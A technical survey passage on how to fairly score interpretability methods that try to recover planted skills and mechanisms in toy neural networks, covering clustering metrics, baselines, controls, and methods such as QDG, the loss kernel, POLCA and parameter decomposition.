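A method's score needs a random baseline because a long enough list of directions will contain something close to any target. In Korznikov and colleagues' 100-dimensional synthetic data, a planted direction's best match among 3,200 random directions has an average cosine of about 0.35. With the same number of random directions in ten dimensions, it would be nearly 0.9. A score of 0.5 could therefore be well above chance in one testbed and well below it in another. The simplest baseline is the score of a random list of the same length.

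The same formulas work for weight pieces if each matrix is written out as a long vector, but the scores can mislead. The simplest kind of piece reads one direction and writes another. The cosine between two such pieces is the product of their reading and writing cosines, so a method that reaches 0.9 on each side scores only 0.81. If a method splits a planted piece into two perpendicular halves of equal size, each half has a cosine of 0.71 with the planted piece, even though the halves add up to it exactly. Cosine also ignores magnitude, so a piece with the right direction but a tenth of the correct strength scores 1. It helps to compare both individual pieces and sums of related pieces with the planted weights.

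### Choices that change the verdict

Many clustering methods, including QDG, must be given the number of clusters. Michaud and colleagues plotted results on a language model for many values of this number. The builder of a testbed knows the true number, but supplying it removes one of the hardest parts of the problem. A fair test also reports results when the number is wrong, for example half or double the true one, or when the method chooses it from unlabelled data.

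How rare skills are treated can matter more than anything else. In the sparse parity testbed with 500 skills, the most frequent skill accounts for about 35% of samples but about 80% of the pairs that share a skill, because the number of pairs grows with the square of a group's size. Warrens and van der Hoef show that this is why the ARI mainly reflects agreement on large groups.

A method that isolates the ten most frequent skills perfectly and puts the other 490 in one cluster would have an ARI of about 0.77, and one-to-one matching would count about 75% of samples as correct. If every skill counted equally, the method would get credit for 11 of the 500, or about 2%.

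*Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) recommends the ARI when the true groups are large and equal in size, and AMI when they are unbalanced and some are small. That advice would favour AMI here, but AMI doesn't solve the problem, because the imaginary method would still score about 0.7.

Gagolewski offers a score that does weight skills equally. It takes the share of each skill's samples that lie in its matched cluster, averages over the k skills, and rescales:

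normalised accuracy = (average share − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The rescaling gives 0 to a method that spreads every skill evenly over the clusters or puts everything in a single cluster. Without it, the worst possible score would depend on the number of skills, which would make averages over several testbeds misleading. In the 12-sample example, the shares are one half for A, all for B and none for C. The average is 0.5 and the normalised score is 0.25, the lowest so far. A drawback of equal weighting is that the share for a skill with only three or four samples is very noisy. Builders can avoid this by drawing more samples of the rare skills, but the method is then no longer tested on the original frequencies.

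A single score combines splitting and merging errors at a fixed rate, but the pair counts let us report them separately. In the example, the method kept together 13 of the 22 pairs that share a skill (0.59) and separated the other 9 by splitting A. Of the 21 pairs that share a cluster, 13 belong together (0.62), and the other 8 were wrongly joined by merging B and C. The ARI weights the two errors almost equally, but merging is probably worse for someone trying to list a network's mechanisms. A reader may notice that two clusters look similar and join them, but nothing about cluster 3 shows that it contains two skills.

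The last choice is how to set the method's hyperparameters, the settings it doesn't learn for itself. If researchers pick the settings that score best against the planted answer, some of that answer has leaked into the method. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) gives an example from a neighbouring field, grouping recorded actions of software agents by skill. The researchers tried five numbers of clusters from 8 to 16 and kept 8 because it gave the highest NMI (0.65, falling to 0.56 at 16). NMI requires the correct labels, which nobody would have in a real application. Purity stayed at about 0.63 throughout, so it would hardly have helped them choose.

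Leakage can be less direct. When Michaud and colleagues applied QDG to language models, they left out the gradients of the layer normalisation weights because these had seemed less informative in toy experiments. That is a sensible use of a toy problem, but the problem is then no longer an independent test of the method. The same is true of sparse parity when a method's inventors kept revising the method until it worked on that task.

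It is safest to tune the method on some testbeds, freeze every setting, and then score it on new testbeds with different planted subsets, different numbers of skills and newly trained networks. Giving the method information about the planted answer matters less if it still fails, as did most of the autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested.

### Controls

A high score is evidence of discovery only if simpler procedures score lower. The most basic comparison is to run the method on an untrained network with the same architecture. This comparison is demanding in multitask sparse parity, because the control bits show up in the gradients even before training.

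"Shuffled labels" can refer to two controls. One shuffles the skill labels in the key but leaves the clusters alone, which gives the score expected by chance. The 0.59 for purity came from this control. The shuffle keeps the cluster sizes fixed, as does the adjustment in the ARI. *The Impact of Random Models on Clustering Similarity* (2017) derives other baselines, such as the average over all clusterings with the same number of clusters. Since these can give different adjusted scores, a paper should name the baseline it used.

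The other version shuffles the correct answers before training. The network can then memorise its training samples, but it has no parities to learn. If a method still returns the planted groups, it must be getting them from the inputs.

Clustering the raw inputs tests whether a method could score well without finding mechanisms. On multitask sparse parity, clustering on the control bits alone would give a perfect score, so a perfect score from QDG would not show that it had found mechanisms. For language models, Michaud and colleagues excluded the gradients of the weights that read in tokens and produce the final predictions, partly because these might reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. But in their sparse parity test, they used the gradients of all the weights, including those attached to the control bits.

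Clustering on outputs alone should fail on sparse parity, but it could do very well on a task where each skill has its own typical answer.

An intermediate baseline is to cluster samples by how their loss changed over training. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) tried this on a model learning addition, where the skills to recover were which digit of the answer the model was predicting and whether the sum involved a carry. The baseline recovered the digit fairly well, probably because the digits had very different loss curves, but it did not recover carrying. The paper's own method, which first projects the loss curves onto particular basis vectors, did find a cluster for carrying, so carrying is the part of the result that needed the more complicated method.

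One can also test a score by applying it to the planted answer, which should get a perfect score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* built an autoencoder from the true features to do this. On one popular measure of how well an autoencoder can help remove a misleading association, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the one built from the true features.

Finally, every comparison needs several seeds for the planted subsets, the network's training and the method's own random choices. The same paper compared four similar autoencoder designs, each trained from three seeds, and on several of the scores a different design came first for each seed. It also gives a rule for comparing two autoencoders that have each been scored only once. If five repeated evaluations of one autoencoder have a standard deviation of s, the two scores should differ by at least about 3.9 ·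 s for the difference to be treated as real. With a standard deviation of 0.02, a lead of 0.05 would be too small. This rule accounts only for noise in the evaluation, and variation between training runs adds to that noise.

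## Recovering planted skills by grouping examples

One family of discovery methods groups a network's samples in the hope that those in each group need the same skill. Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG) groups samples with similar gradients. The loss kernel measures whether two samples' losses rise and fall together when the weights change slightly. Two more methods compare how the network improved on each sample during training. Researchers have tried all four on tasks with known skills, but with very different tests.

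### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

QDG, which Michaud and colleagues introduced, has four steps:

1. Choose samples that the network predicts correctly, and compute the loss gradient g_i on each one. A sample that the network gets wrong may have no working mechanism to find.
2. Divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. For each pair of samples, compute the cosine similarity c of their gradients and convert it to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(c)/π. This is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 0 for opposite ones.
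4. Run spectral clustering on the table of similarities, with a number of clusters chosen by the user. Spectral clustering gives each sample a few coordinates, such that very similar samples end up close together, and then divides the samples by those coordinates.

For the planted test, Michaud and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on the 500-skill version of multitask sparse parity. They drew 10,000 samples at the planted frequencies, keeping only those with a loss close to zero, and ran QDG on the gradients of all the weights. When they arranged the similarity table by planted skill, they found that samples of the same skill were more alike on average than samples of different skills.

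They then checked the cluster sizes. If each cluster held one skill, a plot of size against rank on logarithmic axes would have a slope of −1.4, the planted exponent. They plotted a curve for each of several choices of the number of clusters, and the envelope around the curves had a slope of about −1.1. At that slope, the largest cluster is about 13 times as large as the tenth-largest, rather than the 25 times expected from a slope of −1.4, so QDG's clusters were more even in size than the skills.

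Michaud and colleagues did not report purity, an adjusted Rand index, a matching score or any other measure of whether the clusters had the right members. They could have computed these because they knew the skill of every sample. The published results therefore show that the gradients contain some information about the skills, but not how many skills QDG recovered.

QDG could not have recovered most of the planted skills from 10,000 samples. At the planted frequencies, that many samples would include about 3,450 of skill 1 and, on average, fewer than one of skill 500. Only about 65 skills would have ten or more samples, and together they would account for 91% of the total. About 117 skills would not appear at all. Getting ten samples of the rarest skill would take about 174,000 samples in total, and QDG would have to compare about 300 times as many pairs. Drawing 20 samples of each skill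 would keep the total at 10,000, but every skill would then be equally common, so there would be no slope to measure.

The higher average similarity within skills can also hide a problem with the answers. Let m be the amount by which the network favours answer 1 over answer 0. To lower the loss, training must raise m on samples whose answer is 1 and lower it on samples whose answer is 0, so the loss gradients of these samples have opposite signs relative to ∇m. In a network with one hidden ReLU layer, one output per answer, and inputs made of zeros and ones, the dot product of ∇m on two inputs x and x′ is

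2 h·h′ + Σ_j v_j² a_j a′_j (x·x′)

plus some positive terms for the biases. Here h and h′ are the hidden activations on the two inputs, and v_j is the difference between neuron j's two output weights. The number a_j is 1 if neuron j is active on x and 0 if it isn't, and a′_j is the same for x′.

No term in this sum can be negative. The cosine similarity between two samples is therefore never positive if their answers differ and never negative if their answers match, whatever skills they need. This could lead QDG to split each skill in two by answer. The average similarity can still be higher within a skill than between skills, because the positive pairs can outweigh the negative ones. The slope would not reveal the split either, since halving every cluster leaves it unchanged, but one-to-one matching would.

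### A simulation of the clustering error

To find out how much spectral clustering distorts the slope, Michaud and colleagues replaced the network with random vectors. They simulated 1,000 skills and gave skill i about 1000/i^α samples. Each skill had a random central direction, and each sample's "gradient" was that direction plus random noise. With α = 1, this gave 7,069 samples, and half of the skills had only one.

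The researchers tried vectors of 30, 100 and 1,000 dimensions with three levels of noise. The highest dimension and the most noise gave curves most like those from a language model. At that setting, two samples of the same skill have a cosine similarity of only about 0.2, while samples of different skills are typically within a few hundredths of zero. They then varied α from 0.8 to 1.5 and estimated it from the envelope of the cluster sizes. The estimates rose with the true value but were off by around 0.2.

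The error on sparse parity was about 0.3, somewhat larger than expected from the simulation. Real gradients may break the simulation's assumptions, for instance if one skill's samples form two clumps. The simulation also has an exact answer key, but Michaud and colleagues used it only to study the slope.

Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, later used gradient clustering to find different styles of solution in a mathematics dataset, and trained a model to use each style on request. This improved results by up to 10%, but better results are weak evidence that the groups are correct. In the paper's experiment on a number puzzle, where the training solutions came from two known search algorithms, even a random division of the data sometimes helped, although it never beat the true one. The puzzle could serve as a planted test because the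 algorithm behind each solution is known, but the written solution also shows which algorithm produced it.

### The loss kernel

A gradient describes a network at one setting of its weights, but many other settings may compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halving those coming out changes the gradients but not the outputs. *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025) therefore compares samples over many nearby settings that all keep the loss low.

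They draw the settings w from the distribution

p(w) ∝ exp(−β L(w)) · exp(−(γ/2) · |w − w*|²)

where w* is the trained network and L is its training loss. The first factor favours settings with a low loss, and the second favours settings close to w*. To draw from it, they start at w* and repeatedly take a small step that follows the training gradient, pulls the weights back towards w* and adds random noise. At each recorded setting, they compute the loss on every sample of interest. The kernel is the covariance of two samples' losses over these settings:

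K(z, z′) = Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(z′; w)]

Dividing the covariance of the two samples' losses by the standard deviations of both losses gives a correlation. If it is high, the same weight changes tend to damage the network's answers on both samples.

The method is closely related to QDG. For very small weight changes, the change in a sample's loss is the dot product of its gradient and the weight change. The covariance between the losses of two samples with gradients g and g′ is therefore approximately gᵀΣg′, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weight changes. If the weight changes were spread equally in every direction, the correlation would be the cosine similarity that QDG uses. The loss kernel gives less weight to directions that would raise the overall loss and also includes the effects of curvature, which matter when a well-trained network's gradients are close to zero.

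Adam and colleagues prove that the covariance between two tasks' losses is zero if the tasks depend on separate sets of weights. The total loss is then a sum with one term for each set, and the exponential turns that sum into a product. The two sets of weights therefore vary independently, and so do the two losses. The converse doesn't hold, so a covariance of zero does not prove that the mechanisms are separate.

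Their planted test used a two-layer transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97. (Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97.) They computed the kernel for 10,000 inputs, half from each task, and mapped the inputs so that highly correlated ones were near each other. Addition and division formed separate clusters. Covariances between the tasks were close to zero, while those within each task were much larger. A single score based on the average rise in each input's loss also separated the tasks, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93.

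A small third cluster contained divisions in which the number being divided is zero, which make up only about 1% of the division inputs. This cluster would be an error under a key with two skills, but the answer is always zero, so the network may well handle these cases by a shortcut. The shared answer doesn't fully explain the cluster, since every other answer to a division is equally common and did not get its own cluster.

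Adam and colleagues say they do not understand the network well enough to establish that its mechanisms for addition and division are disjoint. They also doubt that networks usually keep mechanisms in separate weights. They gave each task its own set of tokens to encourage separate mechanisms, which makes the test easier because anyone could sort the inputs perfectly by their tokens. The weights that read each task's tokens are also used only for that task, so some separation would be likely even if the middle layers treated both tasks the same way.

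They found a similar problem with output labels. Noise in the weights that produce the final predictions makes the losses of all samples with the same label rise or fall together. They could recover the labels perfectly after ten steps of the sampling procedure on an untrained model, which has no skills to find. They note that gradient methods have the same problem, which fits the calculation for QDG above. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) addresses a related concern in a small Pythia model and reports clusters that separate tokens by their function and not only by their identity.

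In a second planted test, the images themselves don't reveal the grouping. Adam and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 1,000 pictures in an image classifier's training set, so that the network had to memorise them. The mislabelled pictures formed a distinct cluster. Their losses also varied about twice as much as those of other pictures, and this variance alone was enough to identify them with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96. But memorising a thousand pictures is hardly one skill, so the cluster may reflect how easily the memories are disrupted rather than a shared mechanism.

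The settings can change which groups appear. In the image classifier, a low γ, which lets the weights move further from w*, tended to group pictures by colour, while a high γ grouped them more by the kind of object they showed. A fair planted test would need to fix γ before anyone looked at the answer.

### POLCA

Predicting a digit of a sum can require two skills: adding the digits in its column and carrying from the column to the right. The loss on that digit reflects the model's progress on both, so comparing whole loss curves may not separate them. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* introduces Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), which divides each sample's loss curve among directions in weight space before clustering.

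The method needs checkpoints saved throughout training. It first chooses the directions. At each of a series of checkpoints, it finds the direction in which the average training loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions already chosen. For each sample x and direction b, it then estimates how much movement along b changed the loss between two checkpoints:

⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ · ⟨b, θ_{t+1} − θ_t⟩ + a correction for curvature

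The angle brackets denote dot products. If the weights moved by 0.1 along b, and the sample's gradient along b was −3, the movement lowered that sample's loss by about 0.3. Adding up these changes over time gives one curve for each sample and direction.

Next, POLCA drops directions along which the average loss rose. For each remaining direction, it drops samples whose own loss rose and clusters the curves of the rest. It uses HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense groups, does not need the number of groups set in advance, and leaves isolated points unassigned. Because each direction has its own clusters, one sample can belong to several groups, whereas QDG allows only one group per sample.

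The test network was a three-layer transformer with nine million parameters, trained to add two three-digit numbers. In 248 + 137 = 385, for example, the tens digit needs a carry because 8 + 7 is more than 9. The researchers clustered 5,000 output digits and looked for the cluster with the largest share of carries, considering only clusters whose carries mostly went to the tens or hundreds place.

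| What was clustered | Share of carries in the best cluster | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loss curves | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Loss changes attributed to individual weights | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| POLCA with curvature directions | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

With random digits, 45% of tens places and 49.5% of hundreds places receive a carry. A cluster based only on the digit's position would therefore score nearly 0.5 in the first column, and clustering by whole loss curves did little better.

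The comparison gives POLCA an advantage. Clustering whole loss curves produces one set of clusters, while POLCA produces a set for each of up to 50 directions, and the researchers used the correct labels to choose the best set. Someone without labels would have to inspect all the directions and might not recognise the one for carrying. The recall figures also leave out the samples that HDBSCAN did not assign to any cluster.

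Random directions are a fairer comparison because they also give many chances to find a good cluster. Their best cluster was 90% carries, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from dividing the loss among directions, even random ones. The curvature directions made a bigger difference to timing. Of their clusters, 36% improved most sharply after the average loss had levelled off, compared with 3% for random directions and none for whole loss curves.

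The researchers tried several sets of directions, kept the one that worked best on addition, and tuned the clustering on the same task, so the scores are not an independent test. The scores do show that POLCA can find a skill that overlaps with others, which neither the sparse parity test nor the modular arithmetic test required.

### Recovering units from a training trajectory

Minniti and colleagues go further and try to turn the groups into a working model. Their network learns to name numbers. For example, it reads the digits 346 and writes "three hundred forty six". They trained a small three-layer transformer on 300 numbers of up to six digits and saved checkpoints as it learned.

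For each predicted word e, layer and interval t between checkpoints, they estimate how much the training updates to that layer lowered the loss on that word:

P(e, t) ≈ Λ_t · ⟨∇L_e, ∇L_train⟩

Λ_t is the total learning rate over the interval, and both gradients include only that layer's weights. Unlike QDG, which compares the gradients of two samples, this method compares each sample's gradient with the average gradient over the training set, at many points in training.

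They then approximate the resulting table, separately for each layer, as a sum of a few units:

P(e, t) ≈ Σ_q a_q(e) · ρ_q(t)

The nonnegative curve ρ_q(t) describes when unit q developed, and a_q(e) is 1 if word e uses the unit and 0 otherwise. The procedure adds one unit at a time, and a word joins if subtracting the unit's curve reduces the word's squared error. Suppose a word has values of 3 and 1 in two intervals, and a unit's curve is 2 and 1. Subtracting the curve leaves 1 and 0, which cuts the squared error from 10 to 1, so the word joins. The procedure stops when the next unit would explain less than 3% of the layer's original squared error. A word can belong to several units. Users don't set the number of units directly, but it depends on the 3% threshold.

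This produced 13 candidate units, which explained between 45% and 53% of the squared error in each layer on held-out data. An unrestricted decomposition with the same number of parts explained 75% to 79%, so requiring units to be either on or off considerably reduces how much of the error they explain.

Minniti and colleagues next trained a model built from these units. In each unit, a gate determines whether the unit is active, and three "writers" add fixed vectors to the model's internal state in varying amounts. Some units can also send messages to later ones. The new model has 36% as many parameters as the transformer and chose the same next word 84.7% of the time. The match was worse over entire numbers. The transformer wrote 70.3% of held-out numbers without an error, compared with 45.7% for the new model.

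The researchers described what each part does by searching a list of simple properties, such as "the previous word is *hundred*", for the one or two that best predicted when the part was active. They chose the descriptions on one set of examples and tested them on another. Of the 39 writers, 23 had a description with an F1 score above 0.7, but only 6 of the 13 units reached 0.7.

An F1 score of 0.7 can be easy to reach. If a writer is active in 54% of the cases examined, a description that is always true scores 0.7. The researchers scored each writer only on cases where its unit was active, which may make high rates of activity more common. Judging the 23 successes would require knowing how often each writer was active in those cases.

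None of the writers clearly handled zeros inside a number, as in 3002. The best F1 score for any writer was between 0.12 and 0.25, depending on the position of the zero. But the transformer made its largest errors on these numbers, so it may never have properly learned the skill. Minniti and colleagues add that it could instead have a mechanism spread over many parts, which their search would miss.

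Number naming is a limited test of whether a method can recover planted skills. The researchers know a short procedure that solves the task, and later wrote it as a program with 20 functions, but the transformer learned from examples and may work differently. The F1 scores measure how well the writers match a list of properties, not how well the 13 units match the 20 functions. The researchers say the connections they recovered are not a unique circuit of the original transformer. Hierarchical sparse parity has a more exact answer key, but they report this recovery method only for number naming.

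### How difficult the tests are

The four main tests differ in the number of planted skills, whether one sample can need several of them, and how easily someone could find the groups without examining the network.

| Test | Known skills | Several skills per sample? | Do the inputs reveal the groups? | Evidence of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QDG on sparse parity | 500, about 65 with ten or more samples | No | Yes, through the control bits | Higher average similarity within skills; slope of −1.1 instead of −1.4 |
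| Loss kernel on modular arithmetic | 2 | No | Yes, through the tokens | Separate clusters on a map |
| POLCA on addition | 4 digit positions, plus carrying | Yes | Position does; carrying takes some arithmetic | Best carry cluster 97% pure, F1 of 0.84 |
| Trajectory method on number naming | No fixed list for the network | Yes | Partly, through digits and earlier words | 84.7% agreement; 23 of 39 writers with F1 above 0.7 |

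Sparse parity has by far the most skills, but its control bits reveal the grouping. Carrying is the most convincing recovery, because no individual input token identifies it and a simpler method failed to find it. But it is one skill in one small task, and the researchers knew what to look for.

None of these tests shows that a method can produce a complete list of skills. QDG had the best chance of showing this, but without a score for cluster membership, its result is inconclusive. The other tests used few skills or had no definite list of them. Each method was also tested on its own task, so the results don't show which one works best.

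A more informative comparison would run all four on the same sparse parity networks, with equal numbers of samples per skill and without the weights attached to the control bits. It could then use the compositional version that Michaud and colleagues built in 2025, in which one sample can require several skills.

Composite samples would be especially hard for QDG. Suppose the loss on a composite sample varies as the sum of two independent, equally large contributions, one from each of its skills. The loss kernel would then give it a correlation of about 0.71 with samples of either skill. This reasonably describes the sample's relation to both skills, but QDG assigns each sample to one cluster, so it would have to choose one skill or create a new cluster for the pair. With 500 skills there are 124,750 possible pairs, too many to give each its own cluster.

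POLCA and the trajectory method avoid this by letting groups overlap. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) does something similar using only gradients, which it writes as combinations of a few shared components instead of sorting them into clusters. Its results come from a fine-tuned model, where the researchers could judge whether the components looked coherent but had no list of planted skills to compare them with.

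## Recovering planted mechanisms by splitting up the weights

Grouping examples can show that two inputs need the same skill, but it doesn't show which weights carry the skill out. Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights themselves. It writes a network's weights θ as a sum of pieces,

θ = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_C

where each piece has the same shape as the whole network, though most of its entries may be zero. Countless sets of pieces add up to θ, so these methods also require that any one input needs only a few pieces and that each piece is simple. Simplicity usually means low rank. A rank-one matrix detects one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. The rank of any other matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it.

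### The toy networks

Researchers have tried these methods on a handful of toy networks. In most cases, they trained the network on a simple task instead of setting its weights by hand, then reasoned about what its mechanisms must be.

The most common is the toy model of superposition, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability papers. The network receives five numbers, squeezes them into two dimensions and tries to return the original five:

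x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W has two rows and five columns, and b is a list of five trainable offsets. If the inputs are dense, the network stores the two most important features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three. If most inputs are zero most of the time, it can store all five, often in directions that point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The answer key then lists five mechanisms, one for each feature. A larger version stores 40 features in ten dimensions.

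A variant adds a layer that returns its input unchanged. The network becomes ReLU(WᵀIWx + b), where I is the 2×2 identity matrix. Every input uses all of I, so the key has five mechanisms for W and a sixth, of rank two, for I. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* gives a more natural example of a rank-two mechanism. If a network stored the time of day as an angle in a plane, a "three hours later" mechanism would rotate that plane by 45°. Describing the mechanism with a separate feature for each time of day would obscure the fact that the same rotation applies to all of them.

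The compressed-computation network from the section on checking has 50 neurons and must compute 100 functions. Its key lists 100 mechanisms in the matrix that feeds the neurons. Versions that split the neurons across two or three layers test whether a method can find a mechanism that spans layers.

### The five-feature case worked through

Suppose the five columns of W have length 1 and are 72° apart:

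```
W =  1.00  0.31 -0.81 -0.81  0.31
     0.00  0.95  0.59 -0.59 -0.95
```

Each planted piece keeps one column and sets the rest to zero. The first two are

```
Z1 = 1.00  0  0  0  0        Z2 = 0  0.31  0  0  0
     0.00  0  0  0  0             0  0.95  0  0  0
```

The five pieces add up to W, and each has rank one. One piece is enough for one feature. For example, when the first input is 1 and the others are 0, the full network computes WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). Adding the offset of −0.31 to each entry and applying the ReLU gives (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0). With Z1 in place of W, the network computes (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) before the offsets and produces the same final output. (A network can make up for the drop from 1 to 0.69 by lengthening its columns.) The ReLU is essential here because it removes the interference between directions that overlap in the two-dimensional space.

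W has rank two, so two pieces would also be enough to rebuild it, for instance one per row. But four of the five features would then need both pieces. The five-piece answer needs only one piece per feature, so these methods should return it instead. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition can't, because they produce at most two pieces here.

The papers on attribution-based and stochastic decomposition measure success with two scores. The first is the mean best cosine similarity, where column j of W is the planted direction for feature j and the candidates are column j of each piece. The second divides the length of column j in the best-matching piece by its length in W, and averages over features. Both should be 1. Neither depends on a piece's other columns, so some wrong decompositions get perfect scores. The table gives both scores for the pentagon, along with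 the one-to-one cosine between whole pieces from the section on scoring, divided by five, the number of planted pieces.

| Answer returned | Pieces | Best cosine | Length ratio | One-to-one, whole pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five planted pieces | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Features 1 and 2 added together | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Features 1 and 3 forced into one rank-one piece | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
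| Feature 1 missing | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Feature 1 split into two equal halves | 6 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| One piece per row | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| W returned whole | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

A method that did no decomposing would score perfectly on both published measures. The one-to-one score detects the merged answers but not the extra piece, so a count of unmatched pieces is also needed. Features 1 and 3 are easy to merge because they point in nearly opposite directions, so a single rank-one piece can handle one with positive values and the other with negative values.

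Chance agreement is also high in two dimensions, where twenty rank-one pieces with random directions would have an average best cosine of about 0.98. The 40-feature version is a better test because close matches by chance are rarer in ten dimensions. For the five-feature network, the papers' plots are stronger evidence, since they show that each large piece has essentially one nonzero column.

### Attribution-based decomposition

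*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first of these methods in January 2025. It starts from random pieces and trains them with three losses:

1. The faithfulness loss is the squared difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.
2. The minimality loss concerns the pieces that matter most on the current inputs. The method estimates each piece's importance from the gradient of the network's outputs, keeps only the top-ranked pieces, and trains them to reproduce the original output.
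3. The simplicity loss penalises the singular values of the active pieces, which pushes them towards low rank.

The user chooses how many pieces to keep per batch.

On the toy model of superposition, the directions came out almost exactly right, but the pieces were too small.

| Method | Network | Best cosine | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
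| Attribution-based | 40 in 10 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Stochastic | 5 in 2 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Stochastic | 40 in 10 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| Stochastic | 5 in 2, with identity | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Stochastic | 40 in 10, with identity | 1.000 | 1.031 |

The developers suspect that the simplicity penalty causes the shrinkage, because it discourages large weights while the minimality loss decreases when each piece absorbs a little of the others' interference. The smaller network was also harder to decompose. The decomposition worked only after they took the importance estimates from the decomposed network instead of the original, a change that did not help elsewhere.

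For the compressed-computation network, the researchers allowed 130 pieces because some always died during training. They obtained one piece for each of the 100 functions. To check that the pieces were specialised, they removed half of them at random, sparing those for the active inputs, and the error rose only slightly. When the removed half included the pieces for the active inputs, the error rose a lot. In both cases, the distribution of errors had two peaks because some pieces partly carried a second function. When the neurons were split over two layers, more pieces handled two functions.

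Much of this mixing comes from having to set the number of pieces to keep for each batch. If a batch has fewer active features than that number, the method must still switch on the full number of pieces, so it learns to spread one function over several. Nobody would know the right number for a real network. The gradient is also only a local estimate of what removing a piece would do, and it can be close to zero for a piece that matters. Memory use is another obstacle, because each piece takes as much memory as the network. If the number of pieces grows with the number of parameters, memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters.

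### Decomposing gradients instead of weights

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (April 2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, dropped the requirement that the pieces add up to the weights. Their method looks for directions in which changing the weights would affect the network's output on some inputs but not on others.

For each input, they pick the network's output on another random input as a reference and measure the difference D between the two outputs. They compute the gradient of D with respect to the weights. One learned matrix, V_in, turns this gradient into a single number per piece, and another, V_out, rebuilds the gradient from the largest tenth of those numbers in the batch. The training loss is the relative error

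‖∇D − rebuilt ∇D‖ / ‖∇D‖

and the pieces are the columns of V_out. Their length and sign are arbitrary, so the length ratio would mean nothing here.

On the five-feature network, the method found five pieces whose directions were nearly parallel to the planted ones, with an error of 19%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference when several features are active at once. Moving the weights along one piece mainly changed the output for that piece's feature, and moving them far enough switched the feature off.

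Chrisman and colleagues point out that although this toy model's features overlap in the two-dimensional space, each weight belongs to only one mechanism. They therefore trained a similar network, with ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs, to compute Ax for a fixed table A of random multipliers. In this network, several inputs have to share the weights into each output. The method found ten pieces, one for each input, with an error of 6.4%. Multiplying the weights along each piece's path gave estimates of the entries of A, which matched the true entries up to scale with an r² of 0.92. This check is more informative than a cosine with the trained weights, because the researchers chose A before training.

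They then planted mechanisms of higher rank by making 30 inputs switch on and off in six groups of five. Given eight pieces of rank three, the method used one for each group and left the other two inactive. But pieces of rank one rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as pieces of rank five, so the error gave little indication of the planted rank.

A network trained to square each of five inputs was harder to split up. Five pieces of rank two each followed one input, but the error was 32%. Some of this error was unavoidable, because with only five pieces, keeping a tenth of the numbers allows an average of half a piece per example. With three rank-one pieces, the method covered only three of the five inputs. With ten or 15 pieces, the error fell and each piece still followed a single input. Only a few more pieces died, so some inputs apparently had several pieces. Choosing the number of pieces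 by the lowest error would therefore have given more than five.

### Stochastic decomposition

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, from June 2025, brings back the faithfulness loss and uses much smaller pieces. Each piece is a rank-one matrix in a single layer, so it needs two vectors instead of a copy of the network. Mechanisms that have higher rank or span layers have to be assembled afterwards from pieces that are active together.

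The method also learns how many pieces each input needs. A small auxiliary network for each piece looks at how strongly the input matches the piece's reading direction and predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by a random number

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays intact, one with g = 0.3 keeps between 30% and 100% of its strength, and one with g = 0 can end up anywhere from absent to intact. The network with these altered pieces must still give the original output. Since setting every g to 1 would satisfy that requirement, a further loss penalises large values of g.

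The method removes pieces by random amounts so that it doesn't mistake two pieces for unneeded when their effects cancel. Removing them by different amounts changes the output, so the method has to treat both as important or find different ones.

This version recovered the toy model of superposition with almost no shrinkage, as the table above shows. Its penalty depends on how often a piece is needed, regardless of the piece's size. Given 20 slots for the five-feature network, it filled five and left the rest close to zero.

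It also handled the identity layer, where the attribution-based method had failed. It returned two pieces for the 2×2 identity, both active on essentially every input. Those two have no correct individual form. The identity is the sum of

```
1 0       0 0             0.5 0.5        0.5 -0.5
0 0  and  0 1   and also  0.5 0.5   and -0.5  0.5
```

and of endlessly many other pairs. A score that compared single pieces with a fixed pair would therefore be meaningless. The published scores for this network cover only W. For the identity, one has to add up the pieces that are always active together and compare the sum. The researchers did that grouping informally, since they knew what the groups should be.

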